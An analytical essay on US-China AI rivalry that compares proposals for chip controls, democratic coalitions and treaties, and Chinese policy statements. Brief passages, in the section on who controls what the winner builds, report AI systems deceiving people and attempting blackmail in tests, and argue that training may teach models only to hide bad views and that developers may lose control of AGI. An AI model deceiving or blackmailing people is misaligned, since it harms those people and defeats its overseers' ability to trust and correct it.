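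The timing is harder to reconcile. Amodei wants the slowdown now, because he thinks dangerous swarms could be 6 to 12 months away, but the wider lead would take three to five years to build. Until then, American companies can use only their current lead, which he says is seldom more than a year. Zvi reports that Amodei responds to this worry in the second essay, arguing that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland's estimates support him on the waiting period, but not on an extra year or two.

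The requests also conflict politically, because each makes Beijing less likely to agree to the other. The New Indian Express draws on a mathematical model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four parameters: the gap in capability, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on their values, both players are content to pause, both race, both prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake.

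The New Indian Express places Amodei's essay in this last situation, which the model calls Subversion. According to the newspaper, the laggard in the model stops sprinting when it comes to expect more harm from a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. Yet Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. Each time an American official says that nothing else would matter if China won, he makes the winner's advantage look larger, which leaves less room for any agreement.

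This is a good argument about what would make China willing to stop, but chip controls do not need China's consent. If they lower *r* enough, the laggard will not arrive in time however hard it sprints. But controls may lower *r* only moderately while making Beijing less willing to negotiate, which would leave America with neither a long lead nor an agreement. Bauschard adds a worse possibility, that an overwhelming American lead would tempt China to act while it still could. Amodei instead expects a wider lead to give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. Nobody has tested either prediction with a lead as large as the one Anthropic wants.

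The newspaper's more practical objection to the proposed speed limit is that compliance would be hard to verify. Amodei models the limit on Cold War agreements that capped missiles, which satellites could count. But a datacentre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

Someone who values a lead only for the time it provides should, in principle, be glad to give it up for a joint slowdown that both sides could verify, since that would provide the time with fewer drawbacks. Amodei also values a lead for military reasons. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he warns that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could "militarily dominate democracies" even if they kept control of their AI. He would therefore want a margin over China even if AI were perfectly safe. Zvi wants him to say whether he would support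 an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's stated objections to a pause include the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, which would also apply to a joint pause.

How much America would have to suppress China's AI program depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. If a few months are enough, America can use its present lead to do the work without slowing China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead America has. If it took five years, then with a 12-month lead and a three-month margin, *r* could not exceed 0.15. Chinese laboratories would have to be held to less than two months' progress a year, which would nearly halt their work.

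Lifland recommends this only as a fallback. He would first have America pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. America would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

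## Superiority as power to set limits on others' AI

Withholding chips slows China only until it can make its own, so a slowdown lasting many years would require limits that China kept to even when it could break them. Several writers want the leading country to use its superiority to obtain such limits. Aschenbrenner sketched a deal with China in 2024, and Amodei developed a plan for a coalition of democracies in four essays between 2024 and June 2026. Both would have the leader set the terms on which others may build advanced AI, but the texts differ considerably on what China would have to give up.

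### Aschenbrenner's deal

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an early safety treaty fanciful. He expects governments to take the dangers of AI seriously only once they understand how powerful it is, and by then they will also understand what it would mean to come second. He thinks some arms control agreements are more vulnerable to cheating than others. The nuclear reductions of the 1980s left America and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could have escaped retaliation by rushing to build more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be far less stable, because the first country to build a few could threaten everyone else. He thinks an AI treaty between equals would be just as fragile, because if a lead of a few months is decisive, a country that secretly raced ahead could overpower those that complied.

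Aschenbrenner wants America to secure a decisive lead in AI before it negotiates with China. It would then offer China non-interference and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for non-proliferation. This is how he wants America to "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". The offer is also meant to protect America by giving China a reason not to sabotage Western projects, which a government might try if it saw that it was about to lose for good.

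He does not say whether China could keep a frontier program under these terms, partly because he never specifies what must not proliferate. Much of his worry is about weapons that superintelligence might invent. North Korea has a biological weapons program but, according to the American assessment he cites, only a "limited ability" to engineer organisms genetically. Millions of superintelligent researchers could remove that limit. A regime aimed at such weapons might let a Chinese laboratory train frontier models if it protected them from theft and refused to help anyone design a biological weapon. "Safety norms" could also mean rules that both Chinese and American laboratories follow.

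This lenient reading is hard to reconcile with what Aschenbrenner writes about treaties. Suppose a three-month lead is decisive and China keeps a program two months behind America's. If American laboratories paused while China secretly worked at full speed, China would have a decisive lead in five months. If China started 24 months behind, it would need 27 months, and inspectors or spies would have far longer to notice. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, then, the deal is stable only while China stays far behind, and he sets no end date for the deal. He states suppression as an aim, and his argument entails an extreme form of it, the indefinite exclusion of China from frontier AI, although he never says so outright.

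China would also have to rely on promises that it could no longer enforce. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory after America, Britain and Russia assured it that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. A Chinese leader who remembered this might want more than a guarantee of non-interference from a country with overwhelming military superiority. Enforcing safety norms would probably also require foreign inspectors in Chinese datacentres, which Beijing would likely regard as interference.

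Aschenbrenner may mean only that America would promise not to try to change how China is governed. Leaving the Communist Party in power would be consistent with his hope that radically different values can flourish after superintelligence arrives. But if the peaceful benefits he wants to share included good enough AI, that AI might help the Party make its rule permanent, which he fears.

### Amodei's coalition

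In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear, perhaps only temporary, advantage in powerful AI by securing its chip supply, developing AI quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. By "powerful AI" he means millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

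The coalition would then have military superiority as a stick and a share in AI's benefits as a carrot for countries that support its strategy to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the worst adversaries would become isolated. Eventually it would be in their interest to take the same bargain and "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the position they held at the end of the Cold War.

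The natural reading of giving up competition is that China would use the coalition's AI and stop trying to match it. Amodei considers powerful AI the main source of national power, so a Chinese laboratory at the frontier would be competing in the field he considers most important. In a narrower sense, giving up competition need not mean closing laboratories. After 1945 Japan stopped competing with America militarily, but its companies went on to take customers from American carmakers.

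Amodei's offer is in one respect less generous than Aschenbrenner's, which promises Beijing that America will leave it alone. Amodei wanted democracies to win the "information war" and to provide AI services that autocracies could not block. He imagined everyone carrying an AI that could help dissidents organise, with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. A Chinese leader who accepted Amodei's bargain could therefore expect foreign AI to keep encouraging his opponents.

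Amodei published *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and America would have such AI. He did not expect this "bipolar world" to stay balanced, because China might devote more of its talent and money to military uses. If China could not get the chips, the result would be a "unipolar world" in which only America and its allies had such AI, at least for a while. They might then make their lead last, since AI can help build better AI. Amodei wanted the unipolar world and thought that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting the chips.

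The essay does not propose a deal with China. Amodei explained in a footnote that the goal is to prevent military dominance, and that everyone, including people in authoritarian countries, should enjoy the benefits of AI in science, medicine and daily life. But if only America and its allies have the best models, Chinese people can get those benefits only as customers of foreign suppliers, who would set the terms. Amodei called DeepSeek's researchers smart and curious and did not regard them as adversaries, but the controls he wanted would still hold them back.

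### Containment, and a way in

By January 2026, China's possible treatment of its own people had become a larger part of the argument. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned that even a balance of power in AI could leave the world divided into autocratic blocs, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. No bloc could conquer the others, but each could use AI to watch and control its own population, which would have no comparable AI to resist with. He concluded that the world should prevent AI-enabled autocracy even where it threatens no other country. He wrote that a coalition of democracies with predominance in AI could defend itself against autocracies and also "contain them and limit their AI totalitarian abuses".

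He opposed selling any chips, chipmaking tools or datacentres to the Chinese Communist Party. He compared defending such sales as a victory for American technology to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. He also wanted democracies to use AI in intelligence work to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", but did not say whether the targets would include AI laboratories. He hoped for an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, some of which he thought should count as crimes against humanity.

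Amodei's proposals fall short of his goal of keeping China from ever using powerful AI for repression. In a footnote he doubts that withholding chips can slow autocracies for more than a few years, because they will eventually make their own. A surveillance state can last much longer, so the coalition would need some way to limit Chinese AI after the chip shortage ended, and he proposes only a norm. His stated aim is temporary suppression, but his goal requires longer suppression unless the norm works or China's government changes. He mentions a stronger position, that people cannot accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists, but does not adopt it.

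Five months later, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described in more detail how countries could join the coalition. Under his proposal, members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their rules for testing dangerous models, share AI's economic benefits and defend one another. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he recommends for America. Those include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home, an end to government purchases of personal data for mass analysis, and a right for anyone facing government action to have AI advice at least as good as the government's.

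Democracies would join first, followed by other countries willing to meet the same standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei hoped that the whole world would eventually join, but if it did not, the coalition would be well placed to "contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression".

On these terms, a reformed China could have frontier laboratories and buy American chips for them. In June 2026 Amodei asked adversaries to give up repression, whereas in 2024 he had asked them to give up competing. The new offer is much better for China's engineers but may be worse for its rulers, because the Communist Party could close a laboratory and stay in power but might not believe it could survive without surveillance and censorship. The coalition would keep denying China chips for as long as China's leaders refused.

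The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, judged the January essay "entirely consistent" with what Amodei had said and done before. This is true of Amodei's wish for democracies to lead and of his position on chips, which he wanted to deny China in all four essays. But his view of how fast to build AI changed. In 2024 he wanted the coalition to gain its advantage partly by "scaling quickly". In January 2026 he wanted to withhold chips from autocracies for a few years so that democracies could build AI more carefully, and in June he wanted the American government to be able to block unsafe American models. He also became more willing to negotiate. In January he was sceptical of nearly all international cooperation on AI, except perhaps on biological weapons, but by September he was proposing a mutual speed limit with China.

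### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed a similar coalition in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The title alludes to Atoms for Peace, the program Dwight Eisenhower announced in 1953 to give other countries civilian nuclear technology. Members of O'Keefe's coalition, led by America and its allies, would commit to regulating frontier AI at home and sharing the benefits of safe AI widely. They would also commit to working together, for instance by controlling exports of AI hardware, to prevent countries outside the coalition from undercutting the first two commitments.

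O'Keefe also states suppression as an aim, but for a different reason. In O'Keefe's plan, members would hold back an outsider because its unregulated laboratories could make the members' own caution pointless. They would not have that reason to hold back a dictatorship that regulated its laboratories as strictly as they did, whereas Amodei would still deny it chips. The leaders in O'Keefe's plan would also accept limits on their own laboratories from the start. Aschenbrenner expects America to be careful, and perhaps to delay for six months at a critical moment, but his deal would not require it to.

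### Which side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Aschenbrenner models his deal on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which he calls the only path shown to work. The regime centres on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Five states, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, kept their nuclear weapons but promised not to help others get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All the other members renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for recognition of their right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

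The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let any state that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 keep its weapons. China qualified because it had tested its first bomb in October 1964, although it did not join until 1992. Its form of government and its lag behind the United States did not affect its status. A frontier AI treaty that followed this precedent would let China keep its program, since it already has laboratories close to the frontier, whereas Aschenbrenner places China among the states that would renounce theirs.

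He is therefore asking for something that America did not achieve with nuclear weapons. The Americans and the Soviets wrote the treaty largely together, and it left the Soviet arsenal intact. It worked mostly on countries that had no bomb and could do without one, often because an ally with nuclear weapons protected them. South Africa dismantled a small arsenal, but it was not competing with a superpower. The Baruch Plan is a closer precedent for demanding that a main rival stop, and it failed.

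The table shows which role each proposal offers China, and what it asks of the leader in return.

| Proposal | China's role | Limits on the leader's own AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, 2024 | Renounces frontier AI | None that China could enforce | States suppression; entails indefinite exclusion from the frontier |
| O'Keefe, 2024 | Depends on whether it accepts the rules | Domestic regulation | States suppression of outsiders who would undercut the rules |
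| Amodei, 2024 | Gives up competing and shares the benefits | None in the bargain | States suppression, with the denial of chips lasting until China accepts |
| Amodei, January 2025 | No treaty; at most a customer | None | States suppression, for at least a few years |
| Amodei, January 2026 | No general treaty; outside the coalition | Transparency laws, and bans on the worst uses at home | States suppression for a few years; the goal entails longer |
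| Amodei, June 2026 | Full member if it gives up repression, otherwise an outsider | Compulsory testing, with power to block a model | States suppression for as long as China stays outside |

None of these proposals includes a promise like the one the five nuclear states made about disarmament in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Although those states have not disarmed, their promise gave the other countries lasting grounds for complaint and let their governments present the bargain as more than submission. Amodei's June proposal, unlike the treaty, offers outsiders a way to become full members. Under the treaty, no country that first tested a bomb after 1966 can join as a nuclear-weapon state.

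The promised peaceful benefits are also harder to separate from military power in AI than in nuclear technology. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent, while weapons usually need about 90 percent, and inspectors can measure the difference. Even so, India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A general AI model that designs medicines may also help design weapons, and no simple measurement separates the two uses. The leader could reduce this risk by letting others use its models over the internet without giving them the weights. It could then watch for misuse, but it could also cut off any country that displeased it, so countries using its models would depend on it more than most treaty members depend on any one nuclear supplier.

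Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, would let America and China both stay near the frontier. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* outlines his "Plan A", a verified deal between the two countries. It would prohibit rapid, automated AI research, so that superintelligence arrived around 2040 rather than within a few years. Frontier training centres would publish their methods, and several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of ability. If the deal broke down, computing power built since it began would be destroyed, possibly with kill switches held by the rival country.

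The kill switches are meant to address the problem that makes Aschenbrenner despair of treaties. A country that cheated would lose its newest chips as soon as the other side found out, so it would gain less by breaking the deal. Someone would have to check that the switches worked and that there were no secret datacentres without them. Kokotajlo's plan still counts as suppression, because each side wants to slow the other, but it is negotiated and mutual. It also rejects superiority, since one of its purposes is to keep any single project from building an overwhelming lead.

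### Who would control what the winner builds

All the proposals that rely on superior AI assume that the leader can control it. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose group has worked on AI safety since 2017, disputes this in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) and calls the entente a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark thinks everybody loses this one if anybody builds AGI, because developers will learn to build it before they learn to control it.

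He argues that training has mostly taught language models not to say bad things, and compares this to teaching a committed Nazi to hide his opinions. He expects AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other software, and thinks research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He would not believe a company that claimed to be keeping such a plan from its competitors, since a company that lost the race would be better off if the winner kept control of its AGI.

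A government that wants to limit others' AI cannot use superintelligence to police foreign laboratories if the superintelligence does not obey it. It could still withhold chips or bomb datacentres, but it does not need to win a race to AGI to do either.

Amodei responds to this kind of pessimism in his January essay, though he does not name Tegmark. He grants that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control, and that some have deceived people and attempted blackmail in tests. But he rejects the argument from first principles that this makes disaster inevitable, or even probable. He says the usual argument assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one goal, whereas his company's researchers find something closer to a collection of humanlike characters, which training can select and shape. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that disaster is nearly certain, but it does not provide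 the plan Tegmark asked for. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower progress, which suggests that he had come to see the problem as more urgent.

Whether the entente strategy is worth following depends heavily on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI, as a made-up example shows. Suppose democracies have a 50 percent chance of building powerful AI first without the strategy and an 80 percent chance with it. Suppose the winner loses control with probability *c*, and hurrying to win adds 0.1 to that probability. The chance that a democracy wins and keeps control is then 0.5 × (1 − *c*) without the strategy and 0.8 × (0.9 − *c*) with it. The strategy raises this chance from 40 to 56 percent if *c* is 0.2, but lowers it from 10 to 8 percent if *c* is 0.8. It is worth following as long as *c* is below about 0.73.

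A reader who commented under Tegmark's post put Amodei's estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that Amodei thought permanent authoritarianism considerably more likely if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with these estimates could think AI very dangerous and still favour the entente, and the commenter thought this explained the disagreement.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that nobody builds AGI until someone can control it, which is what Tegmark wants. He would have America and China each ban uncontrollable AI out of self-interest, as countries ban unsafe medicines, and develop "tool AI", his term for AI that people can control and use for specific goals. AGI developers would have to give quantitative guarantees, as makers of jet engines do. He puts the engines' failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour. Amodei wrote in January that if democracies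 stopped, autocracies would keep going, and that he saw no way to persuade them to stop. Tegmark answers that they need no persuading, because no government wants to lose control to a machine. This is convincing only if Beijing and Washington both come to share his view of the danger, because a government that expected to keep control of its own AGI would not have that reason to stop.

Tegmark doesn't object to binding other countries. Once America and China have adopted their standards, he expects them to have an incentive to cooperate in "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world to follow suit". So he too states suppression as an aim. But under his plan China would help to enforce the rules, and the ban would apply to the enforcers' own laboratories.

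### Making AI a matter of survival

Another objection is that these proposals help create the danger they are meant to avert. The Danish scholar Ole Wæver and his colleagues introduced the term "securitisation" for when leaders present an issue as a threat to a group's survival to justify measures that people would not normally accept. The worry is that when American writers and officials describe Chinese AI as a mortal danger and Washington restricts China's access to chips, Beijing concludes that America means to keep China weak and puts more money and soldiers into AI. Americans then cite this as proof that they were right. Tegmark makes a version of this argument when he writes that an entente "virtually guarantees" that China will race too.

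Aschenbrenner is open to the charge because he thinks China has not yet grasped the importance of AGI, and his essay might help change that. It argues that America's survival depends on winning and that the winner could disarm any rival.

Aschenbrenner's best defence is that China will recognise the importance of AI whatever anyone writes. In *Situational Awareness* he expects the Chinese Communist Party to notice when AI starts to replace software engineers and when companies spend a trillion dollars on a datacentre. Nobody can hide these things, and China published its own plan for AI leadership seven years before his essay. If AI does confer decisive power, keeping quiet about it would only leave democracies unprepared.

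This is a good answer to the charge that he alerted China to the importance of AI, but a weaker one to the question of what China thinks America will do with AI. A Chinese official could know that AI is powerful and still expect to live with an American lead, as China has lived with a much larger American nuclear arsenal. That official has more reason to race if American writers propose using the lead to decide what China may build. Aschenbrenner and Amodei each offer China something to make losing tolerable, but China can also infer from such an offer that America intends to be in a position to dictate. It's hard to say how much the rhetoric adds, because nobody can test the effect of the chip controls without it.

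Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, objects to dividing countries into friends and enemies. It mocks Amodei for thinking that "We (the Good Democracies) must stop Them (the Bad Autocracies)", and complains that he is arming the American military under a president who, it says, had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. If the leading country is itself aggressive, giving it power over everyone else's AI may not make the world safer.

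In his January essay, Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI as the next most serious danger after the Chinese Communist Party, ahead of AI companies like his own. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. But when he listed the safeguards that coalition members should have, he noted that American law still lets the government buy and analyse citizens' data in bulk. America would therefore be leading a coalition that enforced a standard it did not meet itself, unless Congress changed the law first.

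Appeals to survival can also support cooperation between countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, presents AI as a threat to everyone's survival and concludes that the great powers should unite against it. MIRI's *The Coalition* cites warring factions that temporarily joined forces against a powerful, immediate danger, and argues that America and China "ought to find common cause" in the same way. MIRI's language is at least as alarming as Aschenbrenner's, but it presents AI as the enemy rather than a rival country. Such an alliance would require both governments to fear AI more than they fear each other, and proposals that treat China as the main danger give Beijing little reason to think that Washington fears AI more.

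## What China says it wants, and how it reads American aims

Chinese leaders also say they want to lead the world in AI. The same test applies to their plans as to the American ones, which is whether China could reach its stated goal while American laboratories worked as hard as they liked. Because China has been behind at the frontier, its leaders have had little occasion to say what they would do with a lead. They have said much more about what they think America intends to do with its lead.

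### From the 2017 plan to Xi's speech of July 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan sought a "first-mover advantage", but it acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and high-end chips and had far too few leading researchers.

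Only one country can be the primary centre, so China has to pass the United States to reach this goal, but it does not have to stop the United States. Being first is a milder ambition than being "unchallenged", the word Trump used in 2025, because it allows for another country in second place. The plan's goals therefore neither require suppressing rival programs nor rule it out.

In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping told the session what China must do to "win superiority in the field of AI", according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a Georgetown University translation of the state news agency's summary. The newsletter Sinocism translates the same words as "gain the advantage". The Chinese term, *youshi*, can mean either, so an American who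 builds a case on "superiority" is relying on a translator's choice.

Xi's conditions were breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools, and above all self-reliance. He wanted China to master high-end chips and basic software and to run its AI on a system it controlled. Other countries cannot cut off the chip supply of a country that makes its own, so this is a plan for withstanding a cutoff. It does not address what China would do to others, so the verdict is again "leaves open".

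China's "AI+" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (CSET, 2025) sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It promotes AI in factories, farms, schools, clinics and government offices, and encourages universities to give course credit for contributing to open-source projects. China could meet these targets whatever American laboratories did, so this plan too leaves open whether China aims to suppress rival programs.

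A month earlier, at a conference in Shanghai, China had published its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which treats AI as "an international public good". The plan calls on all parties to respect national sovereignty, to work mainly through the United Nations, and to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The last request would require America to give up its chip controls, while requiring much less of China. If China took the lead in AI and followed the plan, it would find it hard to withhold technology from a rival. But the plan is a general appeal and makes no commitment about China's own conduct, so it does not rule out China suppressing rival programs.

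Xi came closest to ruling out suppression on 17 July 2026, at the same annual conference. He said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). He asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and to stop putting one country's security above that of others. He announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed the year before, had been set up in Shanghai, and offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He also wanted AI to remain under human control.

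If Xi meant what he said, he does not want a Chinese monopoly any more than an American one. But he did not say that China would let American laboratories continue if it could stop them, and a country that cannot have a monopoly gives up little by opposing monopolies. In 1946 the Soviet Union, which had no atomic bomb, responded to the Baruch Plan by proposing to ban all such bombs, and it tested its own three years later. Xi's speech therefore also leaves open the possibility of suppressing rival programs, though it leans further towards restraint than any American presidential document of the same period.

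China's other 2026 statements fit the same pattern. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) summarises a plan for international cooperation on data, computing power and open-source software, which several ministries issued the day Xi spoke. In *China's AI Strategy* (2026), Balavadze reads the new Five-Year Plan as an attempt to make AI as common as electricity by 2030. Neither goal depends on what happens to American research.

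### Soldiers and the security minister

Chinese military writers use "intelligentized" to describe warfare in which AI does much of the sensing, targeting and deciding. In its 2019 defence white paper, China described this kind of warfare as "on the horizon" and admitted that its armed forces still lagged far behind the world's best. Elsa Kania, who helped translate the 2017 plan, described in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) how Chinese officers hoped to leap ahead of America by mastering it. Some expected machines to fight too fast for human commanders to follow.

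The state security minister, Chen Yixin, made a related argument in an official Chinese magazine in September 2026. According to Dima (2026), *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea*, Chen argued that the American military's use of AI in the war between Israel and Iran had shown a fundamental change in how countries fight. In his view, whoever used algorithms to find and identify targets more precisely could take the initiative on the battlefield.

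Overtaking America in this sense means outcompeting it by fielding better AI. Neither the white paper nor Kania's study describes a plan to halt an American AI program in peacetime. Chinese doctrine does call for crippling an enemy's command networks in a war, and a datacentre that ran American weapons might then be a target. But a general who would bomb that datacentre during a war over Taiwan would not necessarily want to close it beforehand. Much Chinese military planning is secret, so published texts cannot rule out that some officer has proposed sabotage. American speeches of the 1940s likewise did not reveal how many officials favoured striking first.

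### Racing to superintelligence or spreading AI

Specialists disagree about what China wants. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, argues that Americans pursue superintelligence almost as a religious quest, while China takes a practical path of building specialised systems that pay for themselves. He expects the American "AI bubble" to burst. Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS, who introduces the English version, agrees that China's leaders have so far favoured putting AI to specific uses, but she calls Xi's belief that AI can fix all the country's problems "no less messianic". Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) also finds that the two countries have different goals, which the image of a race obscures. It places America ahead in large models and software agents, and China ahead in physical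 AI, such as robots.

Tarun Chhabra, who leads national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" over the most critical technologies and does not seek coexistence (Chhabra, 2025). He cites as evidence China's wider industrial strategy, which aims to free China from dependence on foreign suppliers while making foreigners depend on China. The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that the two countries want fundamentally different world orders and that AI is a means of shaping the order that prevails.

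This is evidence of how much power China wants, but it bears only indirectly on superintelligence, because a government can also seek dominance by selling cheap robots and good-enough models to everyone. Di urges Beijing to do something similar, using subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. His proposal closely resembles Washington's program for exporting American AI and is just as hard to classify.

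Chinese companies provide better evidence of a race. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and that superintelligence was the goal. A government that wanted only practical applications could still end up sponsoring a race if its leading companies wanted one. The "AI+" plan's goals include applications in farms and clinics, but also breakthroughs in very large computing clusters and basic theory, which a frontier program would need.

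The adoption targets are evidence on the other side, because officials across China learn from them what their superiors want. But nobody knows how much the emphasis on adoption is due to the chip shortage. A country that cannot buy enough chips to train the largest models has good reason to promote smaller models, and might change its mind if it had the chips. The best test would be how China used a sudden abundance of computing power. If most of it went into a few enormous training runs, Chhabra's camp would have a much stronger case.

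Some people hold firm views despite the uncertainty. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, accuses Anthropic of holding its beliefs about the contest with the "infallible faith" of a religion. The same criticism applies to anyone who is sure that Beijing has no interest in superintelligence. Even proof that China was racing to superintelligence would not show whether it would use it to close American laboratories, and its published plans don't show this either.

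### How Beijing reads American aims

Chinese officials and state media have been much less hesitant about American intentions. As early as March 2025, Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) accused Washington of "expanding its suppression tactics to AI", citing a ban on DeepSeek on Commerce Department devices and calls for tighter controls on open-source models. The Global Times is a nationalist tabloid owned by the Communist Party's main newspaper, so it often states the official line more harshly than officials do. In August 2026, China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) described American limits on chips, chipmaking and cloud computing as a "three-pronged containment strategy".

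Amodei's September essay drew the sharpest response. A Global Times editorial the next day called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the editorial as saying the essay's true agenda was to curb China's AI, preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of global AI governance. The editorial also argued that excluding China would make loss of control over AI more likely.

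Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports a more commercial interpretation from China Daily. The newspaper said that Amodei and the executives who backed him wanted to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It still urged the American and Chinese governments to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone.

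Officials were milder. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI and serve nobody. A separate American government advisory had accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation. The Commerce Ministry called those claims groundless and accused America of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

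The Global Times was right that Amodei wanted to slow Chinese laboratories. But he also wrote that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China", which is hard to reconcile with shutting China out. Calling safety a cover story also doesn't explain why he later delayed his own company's next model. And the editorial treated an executive's essay as Washington's agenda. The chip controls are US government policy, but Trump rejected the call for a slowdown within days.

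State media write to persuade, both at home and in the developing countries whose support China wants, so their editorials are an uncertain guide to what Chinese leaders believe. Chen's article is somewhat better evidence because in it he instructs China's own officials. He calls AI the "main arena of global technological competition", as translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026*. His account of China's own policy stresses self-reliance, practical use and security, but does not settle whether China would try to suppress other countries' programs.

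Chen warned that countries ahead in AI might invoke national security to restrict technology, "monopolize" standards and build closed systems. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) notes that he did not mention Amodei's or OpenAI's calls to slow down. He seems to have reached the same conclusion as the editorial writers independently of the essay, or at least to be following an already settled position.

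Chinese writers find the same pattern even in American measures that were not aimed at China alone. *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the American government told Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to two of its most advanced models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it took the models offline for everyone, including Americans. Wang and Zhang still likened the episode to Cold War tactics.

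### Hurrying, hiding and retaliating

China acts on what it expects America to do, so its reading of American aims would matter even if every American leader privately meant to leave Chinese laboratories alone. China can have reason to hurry without being certain that America would close them. Suppose an extra effort by China would lower the chance of a decisive American lead by ten percentage points. Chinese leaders count the forced closure of their laboratories as a loss of 100, and the effort, including the added risk of accidents, as a loss of 2. If *q* is the chance that a dominant America would close the laboratories, the effort reduces the expected loss from closure by 10 × *q*, so it is worth making whenever *q* is above 20 percent. An official who saw a 70 percent chance of American restraint would still hurry, because the remaining 30 percent chance of closure is above that threshold.

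Some of China's hurry has causes other than fear of suppression. The State Council set its 2030 goal five years before the main American chip controls, when it was already worried about high-end chips. So fear of suppression cannot explain the ambition, though it may well explain some of the urgency. Kyle Chan of Brookings, whom Dima quotes, thinks Chen's warnings reflect a broader view that Beijing must move faster to use AI to find software flaws and defend itself.

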